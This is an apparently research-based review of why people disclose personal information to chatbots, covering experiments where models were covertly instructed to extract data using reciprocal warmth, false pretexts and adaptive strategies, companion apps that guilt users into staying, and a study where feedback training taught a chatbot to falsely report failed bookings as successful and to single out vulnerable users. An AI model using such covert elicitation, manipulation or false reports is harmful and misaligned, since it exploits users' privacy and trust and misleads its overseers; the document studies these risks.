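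Usefulness also doesn't fully explain the experiments' results. Moon's computer understood nothing, and Kleinert's partners could not react to what participants wrote, but people still revealed more about themselves when the other side did the same. Being understood may increase disclosure, but people don't need it to confide.

### What the pooled studies add

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments that compared how people treat human and artificial partners who perform equally well. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to concerns about friendly chatbots. It pools 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants in total, on the effects of giving a health chatbot better conversational skills, such as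 empathetic replies, small talk, humour and talking about itself. The table gives differences as *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for small samples.

| Pooled by | Comparison | Outcome | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Artificial against human partner | Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Artificial against human partner | How likeable the partner seemed | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
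| Qin and colleagues | More against less conversational skill | Opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Qin and colleagues | More against less conversational skill | Users' psychological state | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Qin and colleagues | More against less conversational skill | Use of the chatbot, including disclosure | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |

Across nine studies, people disclosed about as much to machines as to other people on average. That is a small number of studies, but enough to make a large average difference in either direction unlikely. The social-response explanation predicts equal disclosure, but the same result could occur if missing human company reduces disclosure to machines about as much as the lack of judgement increases it.

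Zhou and colleagues also found evidence that people don't treat computers as full social partners. People were much less generous and helpful towards machines than towards other people (*g* = −0.65), for instance when sharing money in economic games. They also liked machines less, although this difference was small and uncertain in studies that centred on conversation. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of automated agents in marketing and suggest that people see these agents as both humanlike and mechanical. That would explain why people follow some social rules with a chatbot but not others.

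Qin and colleagues found that conversational skill clearly improves what people think of a chatbot and how they feel, but found no clear effect on use. Their "use" category combines how much people disclosed with whether they intended to use the chatbot again, so the result doesn't show whether conversational skill affects disclosure. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) covers text-based chatbots in general, but social responses also include much more than disclosure.

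The results Qin averaged also varied a lot between experiments, by more than chance would explain. The effect on use was smaller in more recent publications, perhaps because people had got used to chatty machines. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and Qin and colleagues judged only one of the 25 to have a low risk of bias.

### If a chatbot dropped its human manner

The social-response explanation has the best experimental support in its modest form, which is that people tend to answer openness with openness, even when they know it comes from a machine. Experiments found this with a plain computer in 2000 and have since found it with chatbots. The stronger version, that people treat computers just like other people, is wrong, because people react differently depending on whether a partner is labeled human or machine, and they give machines little in economic games.

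People may open up to machines because they do not feel judged. This explains disclosure about embarrassing subjects well, but not disclosure in general, since people do not disclose more to machines overall. People may also disclose information because it makes the chatbot more useful. This is the most natural explanation when someone uses a chatbot to get something done, but the evidence for it is mainly self-reported. An experiment could easily strengthen that evidence.

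The explanations lead to different predictions about a chatbot that stops acting human, with no personal name, expressions of feeling, stories about itself or sympathetic questions.

| Explanation | Effect on disclosure | What would change most |
|---|---|---|
| Social response | It falls | Feelings and relationships, such as the tenant's break-up |
| Non-judgement | It stays the same or rises | Embarrassing facts, such as debts |
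| Usefulness | It hardly changes if the help is as good | Little, though users would drop details that no longer seemed to improve the answer |

Under the social-response explanation, the effect of making a chatbot less friendly depends on which friendly features are removed. Moon's computer had almost none except statements about itself, and those were enough to get people to disclose personal information. A company could therefore remove a chatbot's name and emojis and see little change if the chatbot still shared personal things and waited for users to do the same. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI might not reduce disclosure much either, since Kleinert's participants wrote only slightly less when they believed they were talking to one.

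If people open up to chatbots because they don't feel judged, making a chatbot plainer may not protect their privacy. A tenant who is ashamed of being behind on the rent might find it easier to tell a chatbot that seems like a form than one that seems like a person.

If people reveal personal information to get more useful help, a chatbot's tone hardly matters. A curt chatbot could tell the tenant that more background makes for a stronger letter, and the tenant would still mention the £1,700 a month.

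## Experiments with chatbots told to collect personal information

Researchers have given chatbots hidden instructions to collect personal information and measured how much people revealed. The largest of these experiments, by Zhan and colleagues, compared a friendly approach with blunter ones. The friendly chatbot obtained less information than the blunt ones, but its users were less alarmed and less likely to give false information.

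### Four sets of instructions

The *benign* chatbot in this trial only had to hold a conversation. The *direct* chatbot had to ask openly for personal information in every reply. The *user-benefit* chatbot had to address the user's request before asking for personal information. The *reciprocal* chatbot also had to help and ask, while offering empathy, stories about other people, reassurance and promises of confidentiality.

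Zhan and colleagues tried each set of instructions on three models that anyone can download: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from the French company Mistral. This made twelve chatbots, each with 40 to 45 users. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those behind today's chatbots.

The participants were paid volunteers, and nearly all had used ChatGPT before. They knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and they could choose any topic. Afterwards they answered questions about trust and privacy, and the researchers told them the study's real purpose. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers.

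The researchers wrongly expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most information, because people often trade privacy for something useful. They correctly predicted that the reciprocal chatbot would seem the least risky of the three that collected information.

| | Benign | Direct | User-benefit | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details obtained | Very few | Most | Most | In between |
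| Perceived privacy risk | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Trust, compared with benign | – | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| Conversations showing discomfort | – | 33.6% | 19% | None reported |
| Share of the 40 people caught giving false details | 7.5% | 40% | 42.5% | 10% |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots did not clearly differ in how much personal information they obtained. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people disclose in return for help, because the two chatbots behaved alike in practice. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, although it had not been told to.

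People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often.

### What friendliness changed

The researchers read the conversations and found no clear difference in how often the three collecting chatbots asked for personal information, so asking less often doesn't explain why the reciprocal chatbot collected less. Its friendliness seems to have led people to answer honestly and without alarm, but not to reveal more details.

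Users of the direct chatbot were the most uncomfortable. One said "I felt like I was being interrogated", and another refused to name even a region. Someone who wanted career advice from a user-benefit chatbot expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. People who felt pressed often kept talking but gave vague or false answers, such as an age range or a made-up name.

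By contrast, one user of a reciprocal chatbot noticed that it was asking for personal information but "didn't really mind", because it was polite and kind. A few people found its stories about others inauthentic, and one told it that an AI didn't need to know such things. But users found its questions about as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's, and they were no more likely to say they had given false information.

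The shares of false answers in the table are percentages of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details, not of each chatbot's users. Zhan and colleagues took a sample of people who admitted giving false details and compared what they had told the chatbot with their records on the recruitment site. They could check 41 people and found that 40 had given false details. Of those, 16 (40%) had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. This check was bound to find few liars among the benign chatbot's users, because someone who never mentions their age can't be caught lying about it. The comparison between the three collecting chatbots is fairer, and it matches what participants said in the questionnaire.

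The totals for personal details included invented answers. The direct and user-benefit chatbots must therefore have had a smaller lead in true information than in the totals, though the trial can't show how much smaller.

The totals also measure how many kinds of information people revealed better than how private it was. Questions about name, age, job and city cover four categories in a few words. The reciprocal chatbot tended to ask about whatever the user had brought up, which could lead to fewer categories but more private matters. One person who wanted honeymoon advice told it how the couple had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage. Most people would probably find that story harder to tell a stranger than the list of facts, though an advertiser might prefer the list.

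The reciprocal chatbot obtained far more personal information than the benign one, but this difference can't be attributed to friendliness alone, because the two also differed in how much they asked. In 84.9% of its conversations, the benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, and every warm chatbot was also instructed to ask. The trial therefore can neither confirm nor refute the belief, held by the people Cao and colleagues interviewed, that empathy alone led them to say more. A few of those people avoided voice conversations because they feared getting absorbed and revealing things by accident.

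The experiment also cannot show which part of the reciprocal approach made people comfortable. The reciprocal chatbot was kinder than the others, but it also asked questions that fitted the conversation better and promised confidentiality. An impersonal chatbot that asked only relevant questions might have alarmed people just as little.

### The effect of a larger model

The large version of Llama obtained more personal information than either small model. Its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they did not see it as riskier or less trustworthy. It often asked several questions at once, and one user complained that most people ask one at a time. After two or three exchanges, the Mistral model often stopped asking for personal information and just answered users' questions.

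A current model would probably follow such instructions more reliably and ask more tactfully, but it might also be more likely to refuse them. The trial's results don't show which of these would matter more. Each person also had only one conversation, so the results don't show what happens when someone returns to the same friendly chatbot every day.

### A form instead of a conversation

Zhan and colleagues later recruited 50 more people and gave them an optional form where they could enter details such as age, income and religion in return for a more personal conversation. Only 24% filled in any of it. Three people completed every field, and all three gave false information. By comparison, over 90% of the people who used the chatbots told to collect personal information disclosed something personal.

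This supports the guess by King, Klyman and colleagues that people reveal more in a dialogue than on a form, but the comparison favors the chatbots. The researchers compared the form with only two of the chatbots, both running on the large Llama model, and did not randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot. People could also refuse the form very easily by clicking a button to continue without it, whereas someone in a conversation has to ignore or refuse each question, often just after receiving help.

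Friendliness doesn't explain the gap either, because people mostly answered a chatbot's personal questions whatever its manner. With the user-benefit instructions, the large model obtained personal details from 97.5% of its users and got answers to 84% of its personal questions. With the reciprocal instructions, the figures were 93% and 88%. These differences are too small to mean much with about 40 people in each group.

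### The "12.5 times" figure

King's College London said in a 2025 press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. That number does not appear in the paper, which compares the groups by rank and shows the amounts in a chart.

The figure may be the ratio between disclosure to one of the collecting chatbots and disclosure to a benign one. If so, it is a poor measure of how much people disclosed, because the benign chatbot's users mostly disclosed almost nothing. With invented averages, five details against 0.4 would give a ratio of 12.5, and so would 25 against two. The words "up to" also suggest that the figure describes the most extreme comparison, not a typical one.

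The release also calls the reciprocal chatbots the most effective, and Zhan and colleagues' abstract describes social strategies as "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". This is fair if "effective" means collecting honest information without worrying anybody, but the reciprocal chatbots did not collect the most information.

### Trying to learn one particular fact

Zhan's chatbots collected whatever they could, but a fraudster may need specific information, such as a phone number. For *Power of Words*, researchers in Beijing told chatbots to obtain a particular category of information while helping people with study, work or everyday life. The 84 participants were Chinese, averaged 24 years old and mostly came from technical fields. Each had nine conversations.

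One chatbot moved gradually from easy subjects to private ones, another made incorrect statements that users might correct, a third mentioned what other people do, and a fourth gave misleading reasons for asking. Two more mixed these approaches, either at random or according to how the user was responding.

On average, the chatbots with a strategy obtained at least one piece of the targeted information in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for a chatbot with no special strategy. The comparison chatbot had the same covert goal and also tried not to seem intrusive, so 20.2% is not the rate for an ordinary chatbot.

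The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper also gives another success rate for the comparison chatbot, 32.7%, without explaining why the rates differ. The six strategies' success rates range from 46.2% to 73.3% and average about 57%. By these figures, the strategies raised the success rate by about three-quarters on average, rather than tripling it.

The version that adapted to the user did best, at 73.3%. Mentioning what other people do led to the most disclosure overall, at 3.71 items per conversation, but only 0.31 of these were of the targeted kind. The adaptive version obtained fewer items in total (3.24) but more of the targeted kind (1.02). Getting someone to talk freely is evidently different from getting them to reveal a chosen fact, since a person can say a lot about exercise and weekend plans without revealing anything that would help someone get into their bank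 account.

Even this contrast needs some caution. The paper also reports that mentioning other people obtained targeted information in 53.5% of conversations, which implies an average of at least 0.535 items per conversation, not 0.31. The two figures may have been counted differently.

The chatbots' success also depended on the type of information they targeted. Chatbots that targeted habits and lifestyle nearly always learned something about them, but those that targeted identifying and login details succeeded in 43.7% of conversations. Chatbots without a target never obtained such details. In one conversation, a student who was struggling to revise gave a phone number to receive reminders that did not exist, a pretext much like those human fraudsters use. In another, the request for a password seemed to make sense, but the worker refused because company policy already forbade sharing it.

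One participant found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. But some people found the adaptive version impersonal when it was trying to get a particular fact, even though it was still the most successful version. If that result holds up, a plausible reason for asking may matter more than a warm tone for learning a specific fact.

The ranking of the strategies may not hold up, because the groups were tiny. The researchers divided 84 people between seven approaches, each with and without a target, which leaves about six people per group if the split was even. Each person had nine conversations, but one very open participant could still noticeably raise a group's average. The broad finding that a strategy helped is much more certain.

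The researchers also did not check whether the answers were true. Participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information, but Zhan found that the chatbots that collected the most information also had the most users who made things up.

### A week with a false friend

A conversation of a few minutes leaves little time for a relationship to form. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens over a week. Its subject is romance-baiting, a type of romance fraud in which criminals steer the victim into a fake investment.

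Researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. One said they had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then used the answers to decide whether to continue. Personal information is therefore useful to these criminals long before they ask for money.

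In the experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both followed the same general plan for building trust without romance. Participants trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One participant called it "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say".

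On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human partners recommended. Whether chance could explain a gap of six people depends on how many participants installed both apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some people may just have preferred the productivity app.

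The result suggests that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and then use it to get something. It doesn't show that an AI would outdo an experienced fraudster, because the human partners were university recruits who did the task as part of their normal work.

In the romance-baiting study, Gressel and colleagues did not count what people disclosed, and installing an app is not the same as revealing a secret. Their participants also thought they were talking to a person, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues found that people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. The romance-baiting study is therefore better evidence about AI systems that impersonate people than about assistants that are openly AI.

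Friendly elicitation is hard to police because the messages contain nothing that a filter for threats or abuse would recognise. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, covering only the stages before any request for money. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating an affectionate joke as harassment.

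### Does research on persuasion apply?

Much larger experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's minds. If the same techniques also made people disclose more, researchers could learn a lot from these experiments about how chatbots draw out personal information.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal stories, were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. Deep canvassing is the strategy in these trials that most resembles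 Zhan's reciprocal chatbot.

A later set of trials also suggests that AI persuades people with facts rather than charm. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed more minds than champion debaters did. Its advantage came from how much information it could supply in a short time. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

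These results don't carry over easily, because persuading someone is a different task from learning a fact about them. A chatbot can try to change the tenant's view of rent controls by supplying information the tenant lacks, whereas the tenant already knows their own income. More facts about housing law might make the chatbot seem more useful, but the tenant still has to decide whether to mention the £1,700 a month.

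Persuasion can be partial, and it fades. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. By contrast, a tenant can disclose their income to a chatbot in a single sentence, and the company may keep that information long after the tenant regrets sharing it. But the tenant can also invent an income, and the chatbot will still appear to have succeeded.

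Disclosing personal information is closer to taking an action than to changing an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to talk to a chatbot that encouraged them to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates, which is itself a small disclosure. Across two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on neutral topics.

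Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign. Even so, it raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective approach, which combined the other seven, raised it by 23.7 points. Appeals to emotion and requests that built up from small commitments fell in between. Since every approach worked fairly well, having the conversation and making a request may have mattered more than how the chatbot asked.

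That fits Zhan's trial, in which simply asking obtained the most information. But the petition's signers knew who would receive their details and why. The effect was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and few people support having a stranger build a profile of them.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in recent experiments on charitable giving, a chatbot's emotional language changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change how much they donated. Similarly, a warmer manner in Zhan's trial improved people's opinion of the chatbot but did not increase the personal information it obtained. Researchers who measure only how users feel about a chatbot could therefore overestimate its effect on what users do.

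### What the information is worth to a persuader

Someone might want the tenant's details because a chatbot could use each disclosure to make the next conversation more persuasive. In the 2025 persuasion trials, however, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point with any method.

Other research has found a much larger effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results conflict because researchers use personal information in different ways, from quoting someone's initial opinion to adapting an argument to their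 age or job. Information about the tenant's break-up and tight budget might be of little use in changing their politics but still be valuable to a lender's advertisers or a romance fraudster.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with about 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was trying to persuade them. A notice that a chatbot is collecting personal information might likewise make people more careful. But the direct chatbot's users could see that it wanted their details, and many still answered, truthfully or not. A warning might therefore lead people to give more false answers rather than fewer answers overall.

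Training can also make a model more persuasive without anyone telling it which technique to use. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind the most, and the chatbot then sent that reply. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Preference training might likewise teach a chatbot habits that lead people to reveal personal information.

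## Whether training for engagement produces elicitation unasked

The chatbots in these experiments collected personal information because researchers had told them to. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, but their training could lead them to do something similar. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies train or tune assistants on signals that rise when users are pleased or stay longer.
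2. Warmth, validation and follow-up questions raise those signals.
3. These behaviours lead people to disclose more.
4. Some of what people disclose goes beyond what their task needs.

If all four are true, such training makes assistants elicit excess disclosure without anyone intending it.

The argument works only if premises 2 and 3 are true of the same behaviour. If training mainly rewarded flattery, but direct questions drew out personal details, each premise would be partly true and training still wouldn't cause elicitation. The argument also doesn't establish how much more people disclose, so even if it is correct, the effect could be too small to matter.

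### What companies reward

The first premise combines two signals, users' approval and the time they spend. Few people dispute that companies train on approval, since preference training is standard for chatbots. Companies can also use their customers' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies have to pay annotators but get users' "thumbs up" clicks for free.

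In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed.

Whether companies optimise chatbots for time spent is more contested. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for this and cares more about whether people do what they came to do. It has also said it looks at whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. This is a sensible measure, but people also return to things they merely enjoy, so it still favours a likeable assistant.

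Some developers openly aim for longer conversations. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose developers measured success by the average number of exchanges in a session. They tested a version on real customers that gathered more context before recommending products. Conversations became longer, but sales did not clearly rise. Asking questions helped the developers increase engagement, but these questions were about shopping and were far less personal than questions about someone's marriage, for example.

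### Why companies want to know their users

Companies also have commercial reasons to learn about the people who use their chatbots. Meta and OpenAI now use conversations to choose ads, so knowing that a tenant has a tight budget can be worth money to them. Memory gives people a reason to stay with one assistant, because they would have to tell a competitor's assistant everything again. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can do more with information about someone's contacts, plans and tastes.

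Companies with other popular products can combine data from across their services. King and colleagues note that some large platforms intend to train models on data from their other services, or reserve the right to do so.

Users may be reluctant to share so much at once. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), American ChatGPT users were unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices in exchange for better service, even a subscription worth $200 a month. The survey predates Dots and Muse, and people may feel differently about a product they can try. But if they do refuse access, conversation becomes a more valuable source of the same information.

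Sales chatbots ask for personal information because their operators design them to, so they are not evidence that training for engagement makes chatbots ask unprompted. *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes one such product, Javo, which answers questions on business websites, works out what visitors want and collects information about potential customers. Tannenbaum, who works for Javo, recommends asking for contact details only for a defined purpose.

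The companies reply that personal context makes for better help. This is often true. For example, a chatbot that knows a user has a nut allergy can suggest recipes without nuts. But researchers who observed 38 people using a chatbot for two weeks found that stored details about a user could also make the chatbot more likely to agree with that user in long conversations, according to Penn State.

A company can profit from knowing the tenant's income without rewarding its model for finding out, so these incentives are not training signals. They do make a company less likely to notice and remove a model's habit of asking personal questions.

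### How a rating could reward a personal question

Suppose raters compare two replies to the tenant. Both contain the same letter, but one ends by asking how the family is coping with the cold. Raters pick that one 55 times out of 100, perhaps because it sounds kind.

In preference training, the model that predicts such choices gives each reply a score. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the scores. A 55% preference for the reply with the question corresponds to a score about 0.2 points higher.

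The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version of this method, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to ask such a question in 10% of its replies would now ask it in about 45%.

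I invented these numbers to show the mechanism, and real training does not reach this ideal exactly. But a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a chatbot. The raters never see the tenant's answer, so the question is rewarded for sounding kind, regardless of what the tenant reveals. If the developer rewarded longer conversations instead, the question would be rewarded only if the tenant answered it, so training would favour questions that people find hard to ignore.

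If 55 out of 100 raters instead preferred the letter without the question, the same training would cut the habit from 10% of replies to about 1.5%. People may well prefer not to be asked personal questions during practical tasks, since most of those Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted little or no empathy from a chatbot when they were getting work done.

People may also mark a chatbot down only for the questions they notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, to 34 people. The participants readily objected to intrusions on privacy, but often missed flattery and wordiness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when focused on a task. Training on ratings from people like these would tend to remove blunt questions and leave subtler ones.

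### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama 3 model, which already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book things like flights with a tool that always failed. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and asked the user for more information. These questions delayed a bad rating, although nobody had rewarded the chatbot for collecting information.

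In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice higher, but a few rated encouragement higher, and the chatbot could recognise these few from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when they were only 2% of users, it learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. If training could teach a chatbot to press only lonely tenants for personal details, a test that averaged over all tenants might miss it.

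The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that a chatbot can learn whatever its users reward. They are much weaker evidence of what real users reward, because the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. The researchers also didn't measure disclosure.

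The GPT-4o episode the following year suggests that real ratings can push a deployed assistant in the same direction, but assistants have not moved steadily that way since. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared 45 models and found that newer ones are better at resisting a user who fishes for agreement by ending a statement with "right?" Ending the same statement with a hesitant "maybe?" still made all 45 models agree more often than a neutral version did, by 19.6 percentage points on average.

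### Keeping people after goodbye

Companion chatbots provide the clearest evidence that emotional language can prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving.

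Five of the apps responded manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did this, so companion apps don't have to behave this way. The audit can't show whether the others do it because of their training, their instructions or the characters that users have created.

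The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied in one of six ways, and people could leave or continue the conversation.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
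| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

According to the paper's summary, these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. The increase is so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly wrote anything more. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half, and in that time they wrote 17 words on average, too few for most people to reveal much.

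Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five manipulative versions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. People can therefore spend longer with a chatbot while liking it less, and a chatbot trained on ratings might learn to let them go. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, so a company that cared about more than the current session would have reason to avoid them.

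Affection may keep people talking for longer. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who are falling for a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway.

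### Follow-up questions in real conversations

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, come closest to observing the behaviour the argument predicts. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Participants said the chatbots ended each turn with a follow-up question, which coaxed them to keep talking and disclose more.

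Some of these partners were general-purpose assistants. One participant told Grok about feeling down, talked it over and felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but Grok asked for more detail about the feeling, including whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief". As another participant left for school, their ChatGPT partner said it wanted to hear that evening how the day had gone.

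These people had sought out a romantic partner, and partners ask about each other's day. The researchers also found many of them through online communities where people discuss such relationships. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that only 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Questions that are common in romantic conversations may be rare when someone asks a chatbot to write a letter.

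Some training has the opposite effect. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that when people showed signs of suicide risk, the open model OLMo 2 invited them to continue the conversation only 14% of the time, and less often as the conversation went on. The researchers considered this a fault, since someone in distress might feel rejected. For the same reason, an assistant that never asked personal questions would sometimes fail people badly.

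*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine undesirable social behaviours, including prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Grok's violation rate fell from 67.3% of the checks to 13.8% in 19 months, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%. The researchers selected messages that had provoked bad behaviour from older models, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Grok's overall improvement may not extend to every behaviour, but it suggests that a company can greatly reduce such behaviour in a commercially competitive model.

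In 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, published a catalogue of 37 manipulative patterns in chatbots. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that the researchers looked at how chatbots get people to keep chatting and share their data. Developers can use a catalogue to learn what to look for, but someone would still have to count how often ChatGPT ends a practical answer with a personal question.

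### Questions draw out more than warmth does

Strong evidence supports premise 3 in the case of questions. Most people answer when a chatbot asks for personal information, and Zhan and colleagues found that a chatbot that rarely asked obtained very little.

People also answer questions that are meant to help them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one that asked users about their situation. Users of the assistant that asked questions were much more likely to respond with clarifying details, such as whether a rash was itchy. Users of the ordinary assistant more often raised further points of their own, changed the subject or left early.

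There is less evidence that warmth makes people reveal more. People tend to be more open when a chatbot is, but Zhan's friendly chatbot obtained less personal information than the blunt ones did. Validation might increase disclosure more slowly, by making people come back. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told a chatbot that they gave up easily when things got hard, and it called this a smart way to avoid getting hurt. The participant trusted it more after that and asked for its judgement more often. We can't know whether they would have told a less flattering chatbot just as much.

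### What people tell chatbots anyway

Perhaps training makes little difference because people already volunteer so much.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) looked for personal information in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In a sample of these conversations, software detected identifying information in over 70% of users' queries, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic such as drug use or sexual preferences. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests. People who paste in an email to translate it also share the names it contains, without any encouragement from the chatbot.

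The 70% figure exaggerates how much people revealed about themselves, because the software also counted organisations and fictional characters. WildChat's users were also unusual in that they got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and some may have used it for things they would not do on their own accounts.

Survey results are more modest. *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 422 people, including some who did not use chatbots. Users rarely shared login details or other identifiers, but often shared their lifestyle, health, standard of living and opinions. Among people who used only online chatbots, about half had at some point shared something about their family life or relationships, and 38% had shared details of their wealth. It is therefore fairly ordinary to tell a chatbot about a break-up or income, as the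 tenant did.

People also share information despite misgivings. In the survey on privacy norms, 35% of ChatGPT users had discussed their personal finances with it, although on average participants did not believe their chats would stay private. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 American users to rate how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots, and the average was 2.18 on a five-point scale. Of these users, 70% were uncomfortable sharing medical information, but only 29% were uncomfortable sharing their income. Neither survey shows whether people shared information despite their discomfort because the task required it or because a chatbot encouraged them.

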